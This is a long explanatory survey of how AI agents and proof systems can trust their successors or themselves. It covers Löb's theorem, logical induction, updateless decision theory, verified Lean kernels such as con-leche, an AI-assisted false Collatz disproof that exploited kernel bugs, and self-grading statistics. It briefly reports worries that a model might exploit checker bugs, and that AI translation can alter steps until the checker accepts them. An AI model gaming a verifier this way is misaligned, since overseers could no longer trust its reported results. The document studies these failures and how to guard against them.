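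The design works only for goals that can be divided into steps, and the agent trusts its copies only about the future. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself settle it. Copying the answer would save time, but the agent refuses because the axiom lets it conclude that the action is safe for only κ − 1 steps, and it needs safety for κ. A commenter on the summary defends this refusal, arguing that if an agent accepted an action because a trustworthy agent was going to take it, someone could tell the agent that it was about to take some arbitrary action, and it would conclude that the action was safe. The reply in the summary is that the copy is stipulated to have done the work itself.

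*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* proposes a simpler rule that also counts steps. An agent X accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts a copy of itself because the proof is trivial. By design, X cannot lose in one step. If PA is sound, Y cannot either, so X cannot lose in two steps, and so on. As with κ, the argument that X never loses relies on the soundness of PA, which X does not have to prove. X compares its successor with itself without establishing that either is safe.

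### Acting on what one is entitled to assert

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) changes the condition under which an agent may act. It adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The main axiom for this predicate is that if A, then A is assertible; the converse is not an axiom. Weaver also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

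Consider a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, the main axiom implies that L is assertible, but L implies that it is not. So L is false. Deriving a contradiction would also require inferring L from "L is assertible", which Weaver's system does not allow.

The system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. One of its axioms states that all the others are assertible, and the main axiom makes this one assertible too. The rules of inference preserve assertibility, so every theorem is assertible by induction on proof length.

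Weaver then adds a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. Suppose the dam controller has an assistant that only proves theorems, and the assistant reports a proof that opening valve 3 is safe. The controller can infer that this claim is assertible and open the valve without checking the proof. *Vingean Reflection* applies the rule to an agent that writes a theorem in a notebook and reads it a week later. Under most of the other designs, the agent could infer only that it once proved the theorem, but Weaver's rule lets it act on what it reads.

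The agent acts on such claims but cannot infer that they are true. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, no false arithmetical sentence is provably assertible. Consistency is not enough, because if the original system is PA with ¬Con(PA) added, the enlarged system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the agent could then justify any action. So the safety of the rule depends on the soundness of the original system, which someone has to establish from outside that system.

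Approving a successor that will itself act is harder, because the first agent has to endorse all the successor's future judgments at once. Weaver uses an infinite series of symbols with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent acts when it can prove that the goal is assertible κ₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on), while its successor has to prove only that the goal is assertible κ₂ times over. Trusting the successor adds one layer, so the totals match. Ordinary whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever, but any proof uses only finitely many of the equations, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists.

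Similar difficulties arise in other logics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid Löb's theorem.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Agents that use probabilities do not need proofs to act. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked in 2013 whether such an agent could have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced that a language can contain its own probability function, P, even though Tarski's theorem keeps it from defining its own truth. For every sentence φ and all numbers a and b, P satisfies the reflection scheme:

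If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

An agent that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is therefore certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, or any closer bounds on either side of 0.7, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains the strict bounds using a probabilistic version of the liar sentence, a sentence W equivalent to "P(W) < 0.3".

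1. If P(W) is below 0.3, the scheme makes the agent certain that it is below 0.3. The agent is then certain of W, so P(W) = 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If P(W) is above 0.3, the agent is certain that it is above 0.3. It is then certain that W is false, so P(W) = 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. So P(W) is exactly 0.3. The agent is certain that P(W) is extremely close to 0.3 but uncertain which side it is on, and gives a probability of 0.3 to its being slightly below.

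If the scheme used "≤" instead of "<", the agent could set both bounds to 0.3 and become certain that P(W) was exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that W was false, so P(W) would be 0 rather than 0.3. With strict bounds, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable P exists but does not provide a way to compute it.

The scheme also does not ensure good decisions. A commenter on the announcement describes an agent that can take a payoff of 5 or choose an option that pays 10 if a certain sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The agent gives the sentence a probability of 0.1, so the option seems worth 9. But the scheme barely constrains what the agent expects to happen if it takes an action it is certain it won't take. The agent can therefore satisfy the scheme and still take the 5, because it expects the sentence to be true if it chooses the option.

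Fallenstein showed in 2014 that this approach is also subject to a version of the procrastination paradox. According to *Vingean Reflection*, it was unclear at the time whether the approach overcame the Löbian obstacle at all.

### What a logical inductor expects of its future beliefs

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method that a computer can run, at least in principle. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it does more calculation. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market. By definition, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount.

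The self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor believes today about its probabilities on a later day. Let φₙ be the sentence that it considers on day n, let pₙ be a probability, and let m be a later day, which depends on n. Pₘ(φₙ) is the probability that the inductor will give φₙ on day m, and Eₙ is its expectation on day n. Then, for suitable computable sequences of sentences and probabilities:

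Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)]

1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if Pₘ(φₙ) is at most pₙ, and rises continuously to 1 as Pₘ(φₙ) goes slightly above pₙ. This gradual rise avoids the problems that liar sentences would cause with an exact cut-off. The strict bounds in Christiano's scheme serve the same purpose. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

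For example, suppose pₙ is 0.9 and the inductor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its later probability for φₙ will be clearly above 0.9. It should then give a probability of at least about 0.45 to the combined event that its later probability is above 0.9 and φₙ is true. In other words, if it learned that it would later be more than 90 per cent confident in φₙ, it would now be at least about 90 per cent confident. If the price of the combined event stayed well below 0.45 on such days, a trader could profit by buying it and then selling φₙ for more than 0.9 whenever the later price was high enough.

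The inductor therefore trusts its later beliefs without first working out what they will be, which a proof-based agent cannot do. But the theorem describes only the limit and gives no error bound for any particular day, so the inductor might still trust its later self far too little on day 1,000,000. Demski and colleagues write that the early beliefs of a logical inductor "can be almost anything". An engineer who has to approve a successor today cannot use the theorem to work out how much the current system should trust it.

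### When an agent has no reason to change itself

*Understanding Trust* studies agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent would trust itself.

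Ordinary expected-utility agents can have reasons to change themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, an ordinary agent would refuse, because paying would only lose it money. So before the flip, it would want to modify itself to pay after heads.

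Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before receiving its evidence, so it pays the $10. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if the world is "fair", meaning that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single decision and never has to trust a later one.

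Another version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. It can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it chooses red again. Their main theorem states that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action under five assumptions:

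- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fairness.** Forcing a response by changing the code is worth the same as giving that response without the change.
- **Faith in its own choices.** The agent expects the option that it will later pick as best to be worth at least as much as the best option it can identify now.
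- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that the response it finds best by itself is also part of the best pair of responses.
- **Knowledge of its decision rule.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0.

The proof compares forcing a later response now with leaving the choice until later. Fairness implies that the forced response is worth no more than the best available pair of responses. The assumption of faith implies that leaving the later choice open is worth at least as much as this pair, and the last two assumptions imply that this is the choice the agent actually makes later. The modification therefore has no advantage over leaving the choice open.

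The agent does not have to know which actions it will take, which satisfies the Vingean principle. But Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption of faith nearly violates the principle. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption by allowing an error ε in the agent's estimate. The proof then shows that no self-modification is better by more than ε. For the agent to come to trust itself fully, learning would have to reduce this error towards zero for all the observations that a modification might affect.

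All the expected values in the theorem come from the agent's own initial beliefs. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs can satisfy the five assumptions and have no wish to change, so the theorem does not show that anyone else should trust that agent. Replacing the initial beliefs with those of a logical inductor would be more realistic, but Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about how to do it. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto did not produce a tiling theorem. Demski's profile for MATS, a research training programme, describes the further problem of determining when a logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress should trust another representing AI progress.

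### Agents that do not act on proofs

AI systems built by training do not need a proof before they act, so Löb's theorem does not stop them from changing themselves or building successors. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged in 2014 that agents reasoning entirely by formal logic were unrealistic, but they gave two reasons for studying them. A self-improving system would probably use formal logic when it needed very high confidence in a property of its successor's code. Similar problems also appear in systems that do not rely on proofs, such as Christiano's, where the procrastination paradox arises.

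A commenter on Demski's *seeking collaborators* suggests avoiding the problem by keeping the learning algorithm fixed while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. The fixed part would never need to approve its own replacement, which would make the system easier to reason about, but this approach rules out improvements to the algorithm itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if the algorithm does change, any guarantee for the old version has to be checked again, because the new one may apply different preferences or looser standards when it selects its own successors. How to maintain such guarantees over long sequences of updates is an open question for systems based on language models.

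An agent that does not need a proof still needs some justification for handing over to a successor, and no general test can supply it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, by Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every possible modification whether it is an improvement. The paper instead accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses systems that accept a change only after verifying it, such as the Gödel machine, which requires a proof. Such a system can correctly approve many changes, but it must reject some good ones or accept some bad ones.

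Test results also may not show how good a successor's own changes will be. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two cases with the same language model, initial agent, tests and first successor. In both, the first update passes validation and improves performance. The next update can improve the agent again in one case, but in the other no later update ever changes its expected performance on any task. The example is about further improvement, but the same gap matters for safety. Tests of how well a successor controls a dam may provide no evidence about which agent it would choose to control the dam next.

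## Proof checkers that have been proved correct

Approving a successor is easier when its only task is to check proofs. A proof checker only accepts or rejects purported proofs, so its designers can state exactly what it must never do. In October 2026, the developers of Lean released a checker that an AI model had written and proved correct, and a month later mathematicians used it on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The checker comes about as close to certifying itself as Gödel's theorem allows. Lean checked the proof that the checker is correct, but that proof needs an assumption from outside Lean.

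### What a kernel does

A proof assistant such as Lean is a large program for writing formal proofs. It translates readable notation into a logical language, searches for missing steps and manages a library of earlier results. Only the kernel, a small component that checks every proof, decides what counts as a theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, describes the kernel as having "the minimum amount of machinery required" to construct expressions in Lean's language. If a bug in a search procedure produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it. For the same reason, nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote a proof.

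The kernel of another proof assistant, HOL Light, has only about 400 lines of code, with ten rules of inference and three axioms. Harrison explains in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that only this code can create an object of the type "theorem", much as only the core of an operating system can run in a computer's privileged mode. The kernel is short enough that a person can read it carefully and that proving something about it is feasible.

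Lean also stores each complete proof so that other programs can check it again. This takes a lot of memory, but it means that another program can reject an invalid proof that a faulty kernel accepted.

### Using a prover to verify itself

In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to verify most of its own kernel. He was mainly worried about variable names. For example, a function might ignore its input x, a truth value, and return a fixed object, also called x, whose type is still unspecified. If a later step makes that type "truth value" as well, the two x's have the same name and type, and a program that didn't tell them apart would turn the function into one that returns its input. To prevent this, HOL Light has to rename one of them first. Almost all known implementation bugs in this family of provers had involved renaming, and one such bug can be enough to prove 0 = 1.

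HOL, the logic of HOL Light, cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved two similar results:

- HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent. Ordinary HOL proves this, because without that axiom every type can be a finite set, and a single infinite set has room for all of them.
- Full HOL is consistent if one adds an axiom. The types now include the whole numbers, all sets of whole numbers, all sets of those sets and so on, and HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to model them all. The new axiom supplies one. Ordinary set theory already proves that such a set exists.

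A renaming bug would lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so even the first result is useful.

A bug in HOL Light could also have produced a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison answered that an unknown bug would be unlikely to show up for the first time in this proof. Isabelle, a prover with a different internal design, could also check the proof. His model of the kernel left out the rules for definitions and some features of the programming language OCaml. One omitted feature let programs alter a piece of text after creating it, a known weakness that made the kernel's protection of its formulas imperfect.

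In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and verified an implementation in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. That work led to Candle, a version of HOL Light whose correctness proof extends to the machine code. The proof still assumes a large enough set theory and an accurate description of the processor. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) calls Candle "the ultimate" choice for users who care most about soundness.

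Milawa, which Jared Davis built for his 2009 doctorate, starts with a simple checker for a modest logic. A user can replace this checker with a more powerful one after proving in Milawa that every theorem the new checker accepts also has a proof the old one would accept. Löb's theorem does not block this proof, because the claim is about which proofs exist, not whether provable sentences are true. The user still has to assume that the first checker's theorems are true. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved Milawa sound using HOL, which is stronger than Milawa's logic.

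Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) wanted a prover that could also infer φ from "HOL proves φ", as an agent must do if it is to trust a similar successor. They distinguished an inner HOL, which the prover reasons about, from an outer HOL, in which it reasons. Their approach required an assumption in the outer HOL comparable to the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory.

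### The false disproof of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, who had worked on the verification of HOL Light, published a Lean "disproof" made with AI help. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

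*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a bug in how the kernel handled certain data types. Lean lets users define types inside other types, such as trees whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If a parameter did not appear in the type's fields, it dropped out of the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it. An ill-formed expression in that parameter could therefore go unchecked and lead to a proof of a false statement. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's long file to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

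Nanoda did check the parameter, but a separate bug meant that it failed to verify a type name in another kind of expression. The disproof contained an expression of that kind in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

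The disproof worked only because it sent the definition straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's ordinary interface, which would have caught the ill-formed expression. Some users therefore proposed restricting the features that allow this. De Moura, who created Lean, rejected the idea because an attacker can also write the compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject a bad proof wherever it comes from.

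Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Two checkers are therefore better than one, but the Collatz case shows that an author who knows both programs can sometimes write a false proof that exploits bugs in both.

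Paulson's main complaint was about the size of Lean's kernel. Isabelle and the HOL systems construct complicated data types from a few simple axioms, outside the kernel. This is tedious work, but a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles such types directly, so it has more code in which a mistake could produce one.

A kernel also depends on the software around it. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed Lean displaying its usual check marks next to an absurdly short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs with every Lean program, rather than in the kernel's logic. It affected a function that extracts part of a text string.

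### A checker written and verified by Claude

Joachim Breitner works on Lean at the Lean FRO, which develops it. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he writes that kernel bugs became urgent because AI models had become very good at finding them, and because people worried that a model might exploit a bug when it could not find a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model do this unless somebody asked it to.

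His first idea was a checker that would justify each of its steps, as it ran, with a small proof in set theory. Whenever it simplified one expression to another, for example, it would prove that both stood for the same set. Users would not have to trust the checker in general, because each accepted proof would come with its own justification. Starting on 30 July, he developed this checker with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, until it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. But the extra proofs made it too slow, and he gave it up.

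The alternative was to prove that a checker never accepts a false proof. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote such a checker, con-leche, in Lean, and also wrote the proof. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that the definitions can stand for sets in a way that makes all the theorems true. No model makes 0 = 1 true, so con-leche never accepts a proof of it.

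Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the set theory used for the models is consistent. Without an assumption like this, the result would conflict with Gödel's theorem. Con-leche is meant to accept every valid Lean proof, so an unconditional proof in Lean that con-leche never accepts a proof of 0 = 1 would also prove Lean's logic consistent.

The verified checker, Con-leche, is fast. On Mathlib, it executes about 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks all 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds using eight processor threads.

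The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the output of a compiler. If Lean's compiler or runtime had a bug, the program might not behave as the theorem says. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. For both programs to accept a false proof, two unrelated compilers or runtimes would probably need to have the same fault.

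Lean's standard installation now includes five checkers: the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presented lean4lean as the first complete checker for the current version of Lean other than the official one. It is written in Lean, and Carneiro has been working for several years on proving it correct. Because it copied the official kernel's treatment of data types, it had the Collatz bug too. Its correctness proof did not cover those types at the time, and de Moura thinks trying to extend the proof to them would have exposed the bug.

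### How much set theory the proof needs

Con-leche's theorem replaces trust in Lean's logic with trust in a set theory. That set theory cannot be ZF, the usual axioms without the axiom of choice. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, shows that even a small part of Lean's logic proves that ZF is consistent. The rest follows from Gödel's theorem:

1. Suppose that ZF proves that Lean's logic is consistent.
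2. If ZF contained a contradiction, Lean could confirm this by calculation. But Lean also proves Con(ZF), so Lean would be inconsistent too. ZF can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if Lean is consistent, then ZF is consistent.
3. ZF therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem means that it is inconsistent.

The full logic of Lean corresponds to ZFC with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. Earlier work had shown that each is consistent if the other is, but this alone would not justify believing Lean's theorems. For example, ZFC with ¬Con(ZFC) added is consistent exactly when ZFC is, but if ZFC is consistent, the new theory proves a falsehood. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino prove the stronger result that Lean and ZFC with these cardinals have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. So if Lean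 accepts a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, anyone who believes ZFC with these cardinals should believe that theorem too.

The assumption behind con-leche is therefore no weaker than Lean's logic, and the proof will not reassure somebody who doubts large infinities. But most mathematicians know set theory much better than Lean's type theory, and if they trust set theory, the proof gives them a reason to trust the type theory too. It also rules out programming mistakes like the one in July, which had nothing to do with large infinities.

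### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that there was no paper, only a four-page announcement and the Lean code. Mathematicians could not begin by reading the argument, so they began by checking it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. It used four criteria that Xena had published the week before:

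1. The formal statement has to be right. Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file.
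3. The code has to prove that statement and not another one with the same name. Volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file, which contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, including every definition it depends on.
4. The proof has to be valid. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers all accepted it.

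*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first day's results. The proof had 175,187 modules and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the exported file of about 62 gigabytes in just under 28 minutes. Con-leche accepted the file's 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4lean accepted every module, though five calculations exceeded its default step limit and passed only when Sutherland raised it.

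The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict because they did not support one of the data types in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it. The missing verdict is consistent with the theorem about con-leche, which guarantees that whatever con-leche accepts has a model, but not that it accepts every valid proof.

Sutherland compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the runtime bug that Ilunga found. The other checkers made the bug much less of a concern. They worked on the exported file, which is inert data, so malicious code in the Lean source could not interfere with them. Nanoda, which is written in Rust, did not use Lean's runtime.

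### What still has to be trusted

Even the strictest check depends on assumptions that it does not prove. Most of the assumptions below also appear in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, which lists those that remain after a user has followed all its advice.

| Taken on trust | How it could fail | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory with large infinities | It could contain a contradiction | Long use and study without one |
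| The official kernel | It could have accepted a faulty proof about con-leche | Other kernels can check that proof again |
| Compilers and runtimes | The running checker could differ from the verified one | Con-leche and con-ron use different ones |
| Hardware | A processor or memory error could change a result | Many people repeat the check on different machines |
| Export, sandbox and comparison tools | They could pass on the wrong statement or let hostile code interfere | Separate tools do the same job |
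| The human reading of the statement | The formal sentence could mean something else | Experts examine every definition it uses |

Only the first item is there because of Gödel's theorem. Logicians can replace this set theory with another assumption, but any theory that proves Lean's logic consistent has to go beyond that logic in some respect. How much a reader needs to assume also depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, and a consistent system that contains PA proves no false Π1 sentences. So to believe the hypothesis on the strength of Alpöge's proof, a reader needs to assume only that Lean's logic is consistent. The statement about pairs of primes is not known to be equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so the reader needs the stronger assumption that whatever Lean's logic proves about whole numbers is true.

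Faults in the kernel, compilers, hardware and tools are engineering problems. More verification and more independent copies can make an undetected fault very unlikely, although each new proof of correctness relies on some checker and some machine. Independent checking can also require a lot of computing power. Xena describes running out of memory when trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and having to use a machine with 96 processor cores that Anthropic provided.

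A proof checker cannot tell whether a formal statement says what people meant, so a person has to read it. Xena gives a tempting formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. An expert would notice this in two lines of code. But to check the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has also proved in Lean, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have done so carefully, and thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that the theorem about them had been proved.

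A paper's written argument also needs a separate check. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean may repair or replace steps until the checker accepts the result. The formal theorem then has a valid proof, but the written argument may still contain a mistake. Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because there was no written argument to compare it with.

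### Certifying a proof and certifying its author

The checkers that accepted the Riemann proof checked only the file. They would have returned the same verdict if a person had written it, or if Claude had produced it after a thousand failed attempts. Their verdict does not show how often Claude's proofs are right, and Claude's next proof will also need to be checked. The model that produced OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts had also produced many correct results.

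Breitner's two designs differ in a similar way. The one he gave up would have certified each verdict separately and left the checker uncertified. The theorem about con-leche covers every verdict con-leche will ever give. Such a theorem is possible because one can define a wrong verdict precisely and reason about the code that produces the verdicts. As Lean's developers simplify the official kernel, Breitner is making the same changes to con-leche, and he repairs the proof each time because the theorem applies only to the code it was proved for.

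Nobody has proved a comparable theorem about a neural network that writes proofs. If its developers release only the proofs that a verified checker accepts, the combined system has the checker's guarantee, however unreliable the network is. But the system outputs nothing when the network fails to find a proof.

Claude helped find the Riemann proof and also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. The official kernel, which Claude did not write, checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and Bailey's nanoda accepted the Riemann proof without relying on con-leche. If con-leche had been the only checker, and readers had taken Claude's word that it was correct, Claude would in effect have vouched for itself.

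## What a system learns by testing itself

Most of what AI systems do comes without a checkable proof, so people deciding whether to trust an AI's medical answers or its control of a dam have to rely on its track record. Often the system produces much of that record itself, by grading its own answers, stating how confident it is, or reporting how it reached a result. Such a record is evidence of reliability only to the extent that an unreliable system would have produced a different one.

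### The gauge that checks itself

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. One day she sees that it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She then concludes that the gauge was right, because its reading matches her belief. She does the same the next day, when it reads "1/4". After ten days the gauge has a flawless record, and she concludes that it is reliable, a way of reasoning that philosophers call bootstrapping.

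A gauge stuck on "full" would have the same record, because Roxanne compares the gauge only with beliefs she got from it. Yet it is hard to say which of her steps is wrong. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* presents the case as a problem for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it results from a highly reliable process and the believer has no evidence against it. If the gauge does work, then Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her simple inferences are all reliable, so reliabilism seems to count her conclusion as justified.

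Stewart Cohen described a similar problem in 2002. A table looks red to someone, so she believes that it is red. If it is red, it is not a white table under red lights, so she concludes that red lights are not fooling her, although she never looked at the lamps. Knowledge gained this way seems too easy to get. She could avoid the problem by refusing to trust any source until she knew that it was reliable. But, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* points out, this leads to the ancient problem of the criterion. To learn that her eyesight is reliable, she would have to use either her eyesight, which she does not yet trust, or another source, which she would first have to know was reliable.

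Cohen later proposed that people can support a source's reliability without using its output. Someone can suppose that a table looks red, reasonably infer under that supposition that it is red, and conclude that if the table looks red, it probably is red. But the rule "believe that things are as they look" applies to people to whom something looks red, and someone who only supposes this does not meet the condition.

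In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) was more hopeful about arguments that use a source to support its own reliability, and called his results mixed but mostly optimistic. Such an argument is not circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion is not one of its premises. If a person can be justified in believing that there is a cup in front of her before she has shown that her eyes are reliable, she can use many such beliefs as premises in an argument that her eyes are reliable. *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) describes his position as divided, since he held that these arguments can justify a belief, but also that beliefs about our basic sources lack some further desirable status that the arguments cannot give them.

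Perception is a basic source because nobody can check it as a whole without perceiving something, but a fuel gauge is not basic, since Roxanne can check hers without relying on it. If her tank holds 50 litres and the gauge reads "1/2", she can fill up at a petrol station and see whether the tank takes about 25 litres. She still has to trust her eyes and the meter on the pump, but they do not share the gauge's faults. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* connects intuitions about such cases with sensitivity, the idea that someone who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. If the gauge had been stuck, Roxanne would still have trusted it after her ten days of readings, but not after filling the tank.

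A system can run tests on itself that could have failed, but passing one is evidence against only those faults that would have changed the result. Suppose a model looks for two factors of 8,051 and finds 83 and 97. It can check them by multiplying, since the wrong factors would almost certainly give the wrong product. Solving the problem again is a weaker test. It would catch an occasional slip, but a model that misread the number the first time might misread it again.

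### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 90 per cent right. It then checks each answer and accepts 98 per cent of the right ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. An independent checker also accepts 98 per cent of the right answers, but only 10 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
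|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| The model's own | 882 | 80 | 91.7% |
| Independent | 882 | 10 | 98.9% |

The general rule is a form of Bayes's theorem:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a right answer passes ÷ chance that a wrong answer passes).

Before any check, the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. Passing the model's own check multiplies them by 98/80, to about 11 to 1, and passing the independent check multiplies them by 98/10, to about 88 to 1. Roxanne's procedure passes right and wrong readings alike, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

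How much a second run of the self-check helps depends on whether it repeats the first run's mistakes. If the two runs' mistakes are unrelated, 64 of the 100 wrong answers pass both times, and 93.1 per cent of the answers that pass twice are right. But if the model misses the same errors each time, the same 80 wrong answers pass again and the second run adds nothing.

The calculation also needs the 80 per cent figure, which the model cannot get by grading itself. It would mark all 962 accepted answers correct, including the 80 wrong ones, so its measured accuracy would be 96.2 per cent and its count of wrong answers accepted would be zero. Measuring how often the check misses mistakes requires questions with answers from another source.

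### What a clean record rules out

A system that has never failed has not shown that it never will. Let p be the chance that it fails on any one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 trials less than 5 per cent of the time. At the same confidence level, supporting a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting a limit of one failure in a million takes about 3 million.

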